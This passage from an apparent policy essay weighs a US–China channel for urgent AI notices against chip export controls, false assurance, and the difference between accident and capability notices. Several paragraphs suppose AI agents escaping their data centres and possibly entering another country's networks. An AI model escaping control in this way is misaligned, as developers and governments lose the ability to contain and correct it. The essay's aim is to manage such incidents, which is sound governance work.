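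American officials say export controls are not negotiable. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security expects Chinese officials to raise them anyway, because he considers them the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. Trump has said repeatedly that the United States must win the AI race and that the alternative is "not acceptable".

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that Guo repeated the position on 23 November, after the leaders met in Shenzhen.

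Chinese leaders nonetheless want to keep the dispute from spreading. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi told Trump they should manage disagreements constructively to keep conflicts from escalating, and that the Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI. This came three days after the chip rule, so the dispute doesn't always stop officials from promising to talk. It is less clear whether it stops the talks themselves, because neither government has confirmed that the November session took place.

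China's foreign ministry also says that the AI dialogue rests on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chinese negotiators could argue that a country under chip controls gets none of the three. A separate agreement for urgent notices would limit the damage if the meetings ended over that argument. It could bar either side from suspending notices because of a trade dispute, though nobody could force either side to comply.

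Chip controls could also discourage notices, because a notice might reveal that a company had broken them. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escaped from a data centre in Malaysia. An honest notice might include the addresses of the servers there, and American officials might discover that the company had rented chips it wasn't supposed to have. The company would therefore have a strong reason not to tell Beijing about the escape. Washington could promise not to use notices in export-control cases, but officials who have just tightened the controls may refuse. A simpler remedy would be to let the sender list only the addresses from which the agent attacked and omit the place where the company ran the model, unless the agent might still be active there.

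McGuire suspects that the September summit's limited results were close to the most the relationship allows. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly called the AI dialogue "thinner than expected" in the Council's *Media Briefing* (2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the Shenzhen summit would not change America's decision to compete with China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times.

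McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. His argument mainly counts against asking for too much at once. If Washington and Beijing put capability notices and accident notices in the same agreement, the first quarrel over a secret model could end both. Accident notices require less of each government, and the United States could send them without giving up much of its lead.

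### False assurance

A channel that exists mostly on paper could make people less careful. Ministers might expect a warning that never comes, and legislators might put off safety rules because the two governments appear to be handling the problem. Chinese critics of military hotlines make a related complaint. Outsiders can't judge how much to rely on the AI channel because Washington and Beijing haven't said who will staff it.

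By the earlier calculation, an official who assumes that the other government reports 80% of serious events will put the risk in a silent quarter at 2%. If the true reporting rate is 20%, the risk is about four times as high. Relying on that estimate, she might reduce the monitoring of her own networks, which would make her mistake harder to discover.

The governments could reduce this danger by publishing what the channel covers, how many notices they have sent and how the drills went, but not the notices themselves. Each should also keep watching its own networks as though the channel didn't exist. They can do all this and still keep the channel. Without it, they would also hear nothing most of the time, and they would have nobody to ask when something odd appeared in their logs.

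### Accident notices and capability notices

Some of the objections apply much more strongly to news about capabilities:

| Objection | Accident notice | Capability notice |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals secrets | Limited, if it leaves out how the model works | Serious, because the capability is the secret |
| It speeds up the race | Slight, unless the accident shows a new ability | Serious if the two countries are close |
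| It invites sabotage | Slight | Serious if the recipient thinks it has little time |
| It may be false | Serious, but the recipient can check some details | Serious, with little the recipient can check |
| It becomes a bargaining chip | Possible | More likely, because the information is worth more |
| It creates false assurance | Possible | Possible |

Concerns about secrecy, racing and sabotage are therefore good reasons to keep news about AI capabilities out of the urgent channel, but they don't do much to justify withholding notice of an accident. Deception, bargaining and false assurance are risks with both kinds of message, and addressing them requires checks and a separate agreement.

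Some accidents reveal a capability that nobody knew about. An agent might escape by a method its developer thought impossible, and B would learn from the notice that A's models were more advanced than B had believed. A should still report the escape at once, because the agent may already be in B's networks and B may discover the method for itself. A can wait until a scheduled meeting to explain how the agent escaped, unless B needs part of that explanation to stop it.
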